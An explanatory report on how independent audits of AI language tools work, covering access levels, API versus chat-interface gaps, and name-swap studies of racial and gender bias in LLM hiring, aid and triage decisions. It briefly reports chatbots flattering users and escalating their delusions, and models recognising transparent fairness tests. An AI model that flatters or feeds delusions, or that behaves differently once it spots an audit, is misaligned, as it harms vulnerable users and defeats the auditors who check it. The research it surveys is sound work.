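# What independent audits of AI language tools measure, and the obstacles to conducting them

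## What an audit of a language tool is

In an independent audit of an AI language tool, someone other than the developer systematically tests the tool against a stated claim or standard. Such tools include chatbots, résumé screeners, programs that correct prose and programs that guess whether a machine wrote a text. Many run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to a request.

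Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), traces this kind of audit to the 1960s, when social scientists began testing whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. An early software case concerned SABRE, the reservation system American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept dropping out of its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". Metaxa also notes that a company under financial audit must hand over its records, whereas most AI auditors work from outside the company, without its cooperation.

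Definitions vary mainly in how much weight they put on who runs the test. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a definition from a recent MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, a group that includes Metaxa. It calls an audit a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards attached to an AI system, and does not specify who must conduct it. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives independence more weight. It requires a named target, explicit expectations, the aim of holding someone to account, and an assessor who is operationally separate from the team that built the system. A separate unit inside the same company can qualify under that definition, but not under the narrower one above. Whether outside auditors paid by the company are independent is also disputed.

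### The parts of an audit

An audit begins with an expectation of what the tool should do. The expectation may come from an advertisement, a statute, a professional norm or an ethical principle. Birhane and colleagues note that it can be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. A recent audit by Metaxa's group examined whether chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude give correct information about abortion law in the United States. The researchers first compiled a record of each state's rules to use as the standard, including limits by week of pregnancy and exceptions for cases such as sexual assault.

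Next, the auditor picks a sample of inputs that resembles real use, because nobody can try every question that a chatbot might receive. The Pennsylvania group collected thousands of responses to many questions that real people might ask.

The auditor then needs a measurement, a rule that turns each output into a number or a category. Checking an answer against a statute is fairly straightforward, but judging tone is much less so. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants graded chatbot replies for flattery, escalation and six other behaviours, and their grades correlated at only 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

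A measurement is of little use until the auditor compares it with a result for another group of users, another tool, an earlier date, or a human doing the same job. The chatbots' answers on abortion law were right about 78% of the time on average, but that average hides the main finding, which is how much accuracy varied by state. It ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota and was much lower in states with tighter restrictions.

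The audit report explains all this to others. Diakopoulos, drawing on the MIT Press book, asks that the report make clear which questions the auditor did and did not ask, what thresholds applied and where the data or the sample fell short. A developer who can attack the method can more easily dispute what the result means.

Last, somebody has to act on the findings. This is usually up to regulators, courts, customers or the developer, because auditors seldom have the power to change a product. In the SABRE case, the rival airlines had the data and the Civil Aeronautics Board had the authority to act on it. That combination is not typical. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, law firms, regulators and others, and concluded that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

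### Benchmarks, in-house evaluation, red-teaming and certification

Several other activities resemble audits, and some can be part of one. *Audit Cards (2025)* uses "audit" for the whole formal process and "evaluation" for the test at its centre, such as a benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or a study of users.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed set of test items, usually with automatic scoring. One example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. An MMLU score describes how a model did on those questions, and it becomes evidence in an audit when an outsider uses it to check a claim about a particular system.

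Developers also evaluate their own work. Grammarly, which sells a widely used writing assistant, says in *Our commitment to the responsible innovation and development of AI* that an internal team gives every new feature a risk category and does not approve it for launch until the developers have made the changes the team recommends. Such a team can see the whole system and fix the problems it finds, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of the results.

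In red-teaming, people or automated programs deliberately try to make a system do something harmful or forbidden, changing their approach as they go. Grammarly has a red team of security specialists who look for ways an adversary could harm its users. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it, because the attackers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures.

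In certification, an outside body checks an organisation or product against a published standard and issues a certificate. Grammarly (2025) announced that it had obtained one for ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate covers the company's management practices and does not show how many of the tool's corrections are wrong.

Researchers often use the word "audit" for work that lacks one or more of these elements. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of whole AI systems and reports that over 66% were concepts or proposals, most had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

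### The model and the product

An auditor must say exactly what is being tested, because an editing tool and the language model behind it may come from different companies. The company that trains or serves a language model is the provider. A company that puts the model into its own product is a deployer, and its software usually reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another and get a reply. Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft's Azure among its suppliers of generative AI or model hosting, and warns that the list may change. The list covers all of Superhuman's products, so it doesn't show which model handles a given correction in Grammarly.

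The deployer controls several layers between the user's paragraph and the suggested edit. The product can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. Grammarly says that it designs prompts for language models, filters content and processes the output before showing it, and that one filter keeps its models away from certain texts. Chatbots may also run a web search. The interface then determines how the result appears, and Grammarly's shows it as a suggestion that the user can accept or dismiss. An auditor who sends the same paragraph directly to the provider's model bypasses these layers.

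An audit's results can depend on whether it tests a system through the API or the ordinary chat window. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using prompts from nine benchmarks. Each prompt was sent both ways within seconds, five times each. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and all seven systems scored higher there. Some rankings also flipped, which could change which system a buyer chooses. On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in the chat window.

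There is no simple way to correct for the difference between API and chat results. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the system prompts to their API requests, the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with a simulated user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theory, and found that the direction of the difference varied by model. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window. Neither group could confirm that the API and the chat window used exactly the same model, so part of the difference may come from the models themselves. Whatever the cause, a test through the API does not test the chat product that people are deciding whether to rely on.

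Auditors nevertheless often use the API, because it is cheap and easy to automate. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 chat-window queries every three hours and used a condensed set of 858 questions in place of the 28,659 in six of their benchmarks. They warn that a provider's terms of service may restrict automated use of the chat window, even for research.

### Performance and bias

Audits of language tools mostly measure either performance or bias. A performance test checks whether the tool does its job, for instance whether a résumé screener can pick out suitable candidates. A bias test checks whether the tool works equally well for different people, or responds to them equally favourably.

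A tool can pass either test and fail the other, as Webster (2025) found in *Fairness Is Not Enough* when he tested the free versions of eight chatbots. He had them rate three fictitious résumés from 1 to 100 under names that signalled Black, Hispanic or White men and women, and again with the name removed. The fast version of xAI's Grok looked close to neutral. The names made no difference to its average scores on two of the résumés and lowered them by less than five points on the third. Webster then had the résumés rated for jobs they did not fit. For a post as a human resources manager, Grok gave 92 to both the human resources résumé and the call-centre manager's, and 89 to the finance manager's, so it barely distinguished the relevant résumé from the other two.

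The fast version of Google's Gemini failed in the opposite way. Webster gave it two service-industry résumés for a job as a finance director, one stuffed with misused financial terms, and it rightly scored both low, whereas Grok gave the stuffed one 92 and the other 15. Yet when Gemini rated the weakest of the three original résumés, adding a White woman's name lowered the score by 8 points on average, and adding a Hispanic woman's name lowered it by 24. These scores come from mid-2025 versions of the chatbots and are a poor guide to current ones, but an audit can still count an equal result as fairness only if the tool can also do the task.

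### Putting a number on a difference

A common measure of bias is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable outputs:

gap = (favourable outputs for group A ÷ all outputs for group A) − (favourable outputs for group B ÷ all outputs for group B)

If a screener recommends 62 of 100 applicants from group A and 54 of 100 from group B, the gap is 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor subtracts one group's average from the other's. A gap of zero means parity, but the formula does not account for merit, so a screener that gives everybody 92 also has a gap of zero. With real applicants, a gap may also reflect differences in the applications. Auditors who want to isolate the effect of a name therefore use a paired test, in which two inputs are identical except for the name.

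The 8-point gap is an estimate. Another hundred applicants from each group would probably have produced slightly different counts, and a language model can answer the same input differently on different occasions. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this random variation. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the audit. For two separate samples of 100, the interval runs from roughly −6 to +22 points, so the result is compatible with no gap and with a gap of 20 points. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 4 to 12 points, and chance alone becomes a poor explanation for the gap.

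A statistical interval covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Wang and colleagues also measured how often two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong, and found the API more consistent by 2.1 points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4. That interval accounts for drawing different questions from the same benchmarks, but it does not cover other chatbots. No interval can correct for a sample that doesn't resemble real use.

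### What the auditor can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs, submit them and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the whole model: its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its internal activity as it runs, and the ability to train it further.
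- Outside-the-box access concerns the model's surroundings, including training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Outside-the-box access differs in kind from white-box access, since an auditor may have all of a model's weights but know nothing about the data used to train it.

Outsiders' access to a model depends largely on how the provider releases it. A closed model stays on the provider's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the provider's interface. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, keep them and run them on suitable hardware, so outsiders have white-box access without needing permission. They still do not get the training data, or the prompts and filters of a product that uses the model.

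Most outsiders have only black-box access and whatever the company chooses to publish. Casper and colleagues described voluntary outside audits of the leading systems this way in early 2024, and two years later Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum that auditors should have, and notes that it suits AI unusually well because an auditor can query a program repeatedly, which no employer would tolerate. It also says that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but the comparisons of API and chat window show that this is true only if the auditor queries the version that people use.

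Experiments could partly settle how much more access an auditor needs, but Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an auditor examine a filter separately from the rest of the system. An outsider who catches the editing tool inserting an error can document it, but cannot tell whether it came from the model, the deployer's instructions or later processing, and so cannot say which company should fix it.

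## Hiring audits that change only the applicant's name

Labour economists were running paired tests long before language models existed. In a correspondence test, researchers answer job advertisements with fictitious applications, vary the name to suggest a particular race or sex, and count the replies. Ordinary employment statistics cannot show whether employers discriminate, because employers know things about applicants that the statistics leave out. Assigning the names at random avoids that problem.

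Several groups have run the test on language models, with conflicting results. Some report that models favour women and minority applicants, and others that models penalise them. A study published in September 2026 used 40,726 requests and found no difference that remained significant after statistical correction. Much of the argument is about how researchers pose the question to the models.

### The test on human employers

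For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were much more common among Black babies or among White babies. They asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people did not associate with the expected race. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé in each pair.

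Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, or 50% more callbacks, about the same increase as eight extra years of experience would have brought. Since 83% of the advertisements led to no callback, most could not individually show whether the employer treated the names differently. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White-sounding applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones. Chance would produce some cases of each kind, so the evidence is the gap between these two figures.

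In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of this gap. Companies contacted men and women equally often on average, but some favoured men and others favoured women.

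These tests measure only the first reply, not who gets the job or what it pays. Bertrand and Mullainathan also point out that some employers may not notice a name or connect it with race, and that people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group.

### A model in place of the employer

A human recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would be suspicious, so Kline and colleagues varied the other details of their applicants and waited a day or two between pairs. A language model that receives each application in a separate request does not remember the previous one, so the auditor can submit the same text twice, changing only the name.

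A test of an employer measures the employer's actual selection process, but an auditor who queries a model directly has to invent one, including the instruction, the job, the form of the application and the scale for the answer. The audits below all measured how models behaved under instructions that researchers wrote, and none tested a screening product that an employer had bought.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

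Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair are identical except that one carries name A and the other name B. The model advances both applicants in 460 pairs and neither in 480. It advances only A in 40 pairs and only B in 20.

gap = (40 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

The 940 pairs with matching decisions cancel out of the gap. They contribute almost nothing to its uncertainty either, which depends mainly on the 60 pairs that disagree:

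standard error = √(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0077

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 A applicants with 1,000 unrelated B applicants, and the model had advanced 50% and 48% of them respectively, the interval would have run from about −2.4 to +6.4 points. Pairing gives a narrower interval because it removes the differences between résumés.

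The usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of disagreement:

(|40 − 20| − 1)² ÷ (40 + 20) ≈ 6.0

If names made no difference, a value this large would turn up in about 1.4% of audits.

If a model's answers were less stable, the changed decisions might split 340 to 320 instead of 40 to 20. The gap would still be 2 points, but the interval would widen to about −3 to +7. The share of decisions that change with the name is therefore a poor measure of bias, because some decisions change even when the prompt doesn't. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite measurements on six clinical models in which 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs of an identical prompt led to a different action. They recommend that auditors measure this noise and report it beside the result.

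### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. A model read each résumé and interview transcript, summarised the candidate's qualifications and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

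They first calculated impact ratios for the unaltered applications. These ratios, which New York City's hiring law requires, compare the selection rates of different groups. The result depended on the cut-off. When only a 5 counted as selection, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. When a 4 was enough, White applicants did better, and at 3 the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and the real groups may have differed in qualifications.

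The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and randomly assigned each version one of three similar Texas universities. As a check, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Across eight models, women received moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally received higher ratings than White ones. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* gives a later count of 11 models and reports that the differences were often just a few percentage points.

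The pattern was fairly robust. With GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, it persisted when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instruction, removed the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for bias when adjusting the models after the main training, but their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

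### Fourteen models and a change of direction

GPT-3.5 showed the opposite preference in a much larger test. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. They created four pairs of candidates for each posting. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Fourteen models judged the same 24,024 pairs. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White-sounding names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black-sounding ones.

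| Model | Candidates advanced | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
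| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers date to May 2023, advanced only the White-sounding applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding one in 443. Every other model dates from 2024 or later, and none significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correcting for the testing of fourteen models. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models with results favoured women, with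 the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and link it to changes in how developers train them after the initial stage. With 24,024 pairs, the gaps within each model are unlikely to be due to chance. The claim about generations is much weaker, because the study included only one model from 2023. Models also differ within a generation. The two Llama models came out four months apart, and the smaller one favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 points while the larger had almost no gap. A version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024 favoured minority applicants in the Texas study. The two studies differed in model version, kind of job, application length and answer format, any of which could explain their disagreement.

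Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points with a gap of 1.6 points that they attribute to the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. That experiment's own figure is 2.1, so the two gaps are practically equal. They still mean different things for applicants, because the companies contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%. The model's gap made little proportional difference to an applicant's chance of advancing, but it implies that the model rejected applicants with Black-sounding names roughly a quarter more often than those with White-sounding names. A model that advances nearly everyone is also an odd stand-in for an employer. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the test of race and 45% in the test of sex, although both tests used the same instruction and postings. The paper does not explain this difference, which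 suggests that more than the names changed between the two runs.

### Rating one at a time and ranking side by side

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) proposed that earlier audits disagree because they require different kinds of judgment. The benchmark covers requests for charitable aid, not job applications. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent and education, varying the cause of the hardship and the claimant's name, which suggested one of four racial groups and one of two sexes. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

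When the models rated appeals one at a time, they favoured minority claimants. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. A 0.09-point advantage is equivalent to raising one rating in eleven by one point. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White ones, equivalent to dropping one place in one of every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black claimants did not place below White ones. The reversal is therefore clear only for Asian claimants.

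When the models divided money between appeals that were identical except for the names, which Lukk calls transparent bundles, the typical model split it equally every time. In disguised bundles, the appeals also described different situations, with race balanced across situations over the whole set. Equal splits between racial groups then fell to 2% for the typical model, and the average gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Random variation therefore cannot cancel out, and there is more of it when the appeals differ in substance. The cause of the hardship mattered far more than race. Claimants with an external cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused the problem.

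Differences in format are unlikely to explain all the disagreement among hiring audits. Lukk's summary of earlier work lists two audits that found models favouring women and minorities and four that found the opposite. All six presented applicants one at a time.

### A test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal appears in decisions with more legal weight. They took 12 invented profiles without names for each of three fields: résumés for hiring, credit files for lending and emergency cases for medical triage. They paired every profile with each of the 40 names Lukk had used, so no group could receive weaker applications than another. This gave 480 applications per field.

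Three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) then judged the applications in three formats. In Rate, a model scored one application from 1 to 5. In Decide, it decided yes or no on an interview, a loan or urgent care. In Rank, it ordered four applications, with ties allowed.

The ranking bundles came in four kinds, 150 of each per field. Transparent demographic bundles showed one profile under four names, one from each racial group. A second transparent kind kept race and sex constant and varied only an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. Disguised bundles combined names from all four racial groups with four profiles of different quality. The researchers rotated the combinations so that each group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each place on the list. Placebo bundles matched the disguised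 ones, except that all four names came from the same racial group. Any apparent racial gap in a placebo bundle must be a false alarm, so these bundles show how often the method produces false alarms.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men, in three fields and three formats. With that many tests, one or two would normally pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, and none of the 36 was significant after it. Their main test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the gap between Black and White applicants in hiring changed direction from Rate to Rank. The estimate was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. They concede that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal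 of the size that Lukk found.

The hiring ratings showed a small advantage for Black applicants of 0.047 points (interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's figure. It was positive in four of the five models. The advantage was 0.045 points in lending and almost zero in triage. Vohra and Ravikiran describe the result as below the threshold for correction, not as zero, and acknowledge that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage in it.

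### How much the null result rules out

An audit that finds nothing may simply be too weak to find anything. One check is a planted disparity, a bias of known size that the auditor adds to the data before running the usual analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in the triage rankings:

| Planted, in standard deviations | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
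| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger planted disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty of 0.067 positions is roughly 0.06 standard deviations, which is in the range where detection failed. The test therefore shows that the method can detect larger disparities, but not that it would have detected an effect of the size in dispute.

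Equivalence tests address the problem more directly by checking whether a gap is smaller than a given margin, rather than whether it differs from zero. A result passes if its whole 90% interval lies within the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's published effects, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The hiring ratings passed narrowly, with a bound of 0.084 points. The hiring rankings failed at first, with a bound of 0.174 positions, but passed after the researchers added 600 disguised bundles per model, which lowered the bound to 0.052. They disclose that they decided on this extension after seeing the first estimate, though they had set the margin in advance.

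For rankings, the exclusion applies only to hiring. The smallest penalty the study could reliably detect was 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, both well above the margin. The bound of 0.052 also comes from comparing Black and White applicants, a restriction the paper's summary does not mention, whereas Lukk's ranking penalty fell on Asian claimants and not on Black ones. For Asian applicants in hiring, the comparison between Rate and Rank has an interval from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations, which is easily wide enough to include a penalty like Lukk's.

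The studies also differ in whether they allowed ties. Vohra and Ravikiran did, because a model forced to order identical applications has to choose arbitrarily, and their position on the list may then determine the order. They accept that their result does not refute a reversal under forced ordering, and that part of Lukk's effect may come from forced ordering. However, none of the disguised bundles came back tied, so allowing ties probably mattered less there than in the transparent bundles.

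The researchers also ran Lukk's original aid requests on their own five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower, compared with Lukk's 0.067, and Black claimants received ratings 0.193 points higher, compared with Lukk's 0.090. Both differences are in the same direction as Lukk's, but their intervals include zero, so they do not confirm Lukk's results. Some feature of charity appeals may cause the reversal, but the researchers cannot identify it with this design.

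### Place on the list and recognisable tests

Being listed first improved a candidate's place in the disguised rankings by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic gap in the same rankings was 0.049. The study's title is based partly on this comparison, but the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data do not establish that position matters more than race or sex. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that many recommendation systems built on language models score better when the matching résumé is near the top of the list. An auditor can rotate the order so that it affects every group equally, but order can still affect groups unequally when an employer submits candidates alphabetically or by date of application.

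Vohra and Ravikiran's own study came close to producing a false finding of bias. When they reworded the rating instruction, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than White applicants. This happened because the schedule for assigning names had paired Black names with weaker applications more often in this part of the study. After the researchers distributed the names evenly, the rewording changed the gap by only about 0.01 standard deviations.

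They also tested whether models recognise an audit. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five possible answers, including a test of fairness, and another was open-ended.

| Ranking bundle | Tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness or bias test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
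| Transparent, race varies | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Transparent, irrelevant detail varies | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised, race varies | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo, one group only | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The list inflated the figures, since models chose "fairness" for 74% of the placebo bundles, which contain no contrast between groups. When models answered in their own words, they almost never described a disguised bundle as a bias test. Disguise therefore seems to work, and the standard design with identical applications is easy for models to spot.

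Lukk suggests that models split money equally because they detect a test of racial bias or have learned how to respond to one, and notes that they split it unequally when the cause of the hardship varied. But the cause of hardship is relevant to who needs help. The row for irrelevant details shows that models tied otherwise identical applicants whether they differed in race or in a hobby, which has no bearing on who should get a job. Equal treatment may just be the correct answer, as Lukk also allows. Either way, a transparent ranking cannot reveal a preference when every candidate ties.

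### The case for bias and the case against

When a model judges one person at a time, estimates from studies with quite different materials lean slightly in favour of minority applicants. This is true of the Texas applications, Lukk's ratings, most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' study, and Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings. Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no decisions did not show this bias, with a gap of 0.2 points against Black applicants and an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Their design may have made such a bias hard to detect, because a name can change a yes to a no only when an application is close to the borderline, and few of their 12 hiring profiles may have been. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, generated new candidates for each posting.

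More realistic prompts may reveal larger gaps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic detail about the hiring context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

The direction of the bias can change with the decision. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men. In Keita and colleagues' study, the same model, acting as a recruiter, estimated an average salary $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. Across five models and two recruiter roles, the male version always had the higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, the versions differed in pronouns and descriptions as well as names, so a woman might be "understanding"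 and a man "technical". In a separate test on 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimated salary in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. The male descriptions raised it in every case.

Changing only the name may not be enough to determine whether a model is biased. Names also suggest social class, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether their models connected each name with the intended race. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about bias, sometimes in opposite directions. Their own audit of pain treatment used stated identities as well as names. None of the 1,386 comparisons in its larger part was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the smaller part could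 not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe opioids.

Both camps conclude that an employer should test the model, instruction and format it will actually use. Even then, a test that changes only the name cannot detect bias triggered by other parts of the application. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the Texas applications, and the differences in selection rates between the real groups barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and sex fairly accurately from the remaining text. A screening tool that deleted every name before reading an application would pass a name test, but could still mark applicants down for a job history or a way of speaking more common in one group.

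## Commissioned bias audits: a testimonial-writing tool and New York City's hiring law

Academics ran the hiring tests above on their own initiative, mostly with models that anyone can query. In a commissioned audit, a client pays an outside firm to test a particular product. A client that commissions an audit voluntarily can negotiate the questions, the method and what to publish. New York City's hiring law sets minimum requirements for all three, but in practice it lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

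### A tool that drafts testimonials

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built a tool called Appraiser to help teachers write testimonials for students applying to universities and scholarships. The teacher enters a student's achievements and some descriptive phrases, a language model writes a draft, and the teacher edits it before the school's head approves it. Before offering the tool more widely, GovTech brought in Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, to check whether the drafts were biased by gender or race. GovTech chose to commission this audit, and Singapore's current guidelines for such testing, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), are still voluntary.

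Teachers enter a student's gender into Appraiser so that it uses the right pronouns. They do not enter race, but a model can often infer it from a name. GovTech's *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials* describes how the team built fictitious student profiles from personal qualities, co-curricular activities and academic achievements, then gave each profile one of eight names. Each name suggested a gender and one of four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Eurasian. The hiring tests swap names in the same way, but there the model returns a decision instead of prose. The team generated 3,520 testimonials, or 440 per name if it used the names equally often.

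### From prose to numbers

The team measured each testimonial in nine ways. One program rated how positive the text sounded, and another rated the formality of each sentence and averaged the ratings. For the other seven, the team sorted adjectives into categories from earlier research on gender stereotypes and calculated each category's share of all the adjectives in the testimonial. Four of the categories cover leadership, assertiveness, independence and competence at tasks, and three cover sociability, sensitivity to emotion and concern for others.

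A regression then estimated how much each attribute of the student contributed to a score. In simplified form:

score = a + b₁ × girl + b₂ × Malay + b₃ × Indian + b₄ × Eurasian + effects of the student's qualities, activities and achievements + random error

"Girl" equals 1 for a girl's name and 0 for a boy's. The ethnic terms are coded the same way, with Chinese boys as the baseline. The coefficient b₁ is therefore the average difference between testimonials for girls and boys with the same record. If b₁ were −2 for leadership adjectives, their share would be two percentage points lower in girls' drafts than in boys'.

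GovTech reports no statistically significant difference on any of the nine measures by gender, race, or combinations of the two. The information the teacher entered about the student mattered much more. Students described as competitive, for example, received significantly more adjectives related to assertiveness, so the method could at least detect some differences in content.

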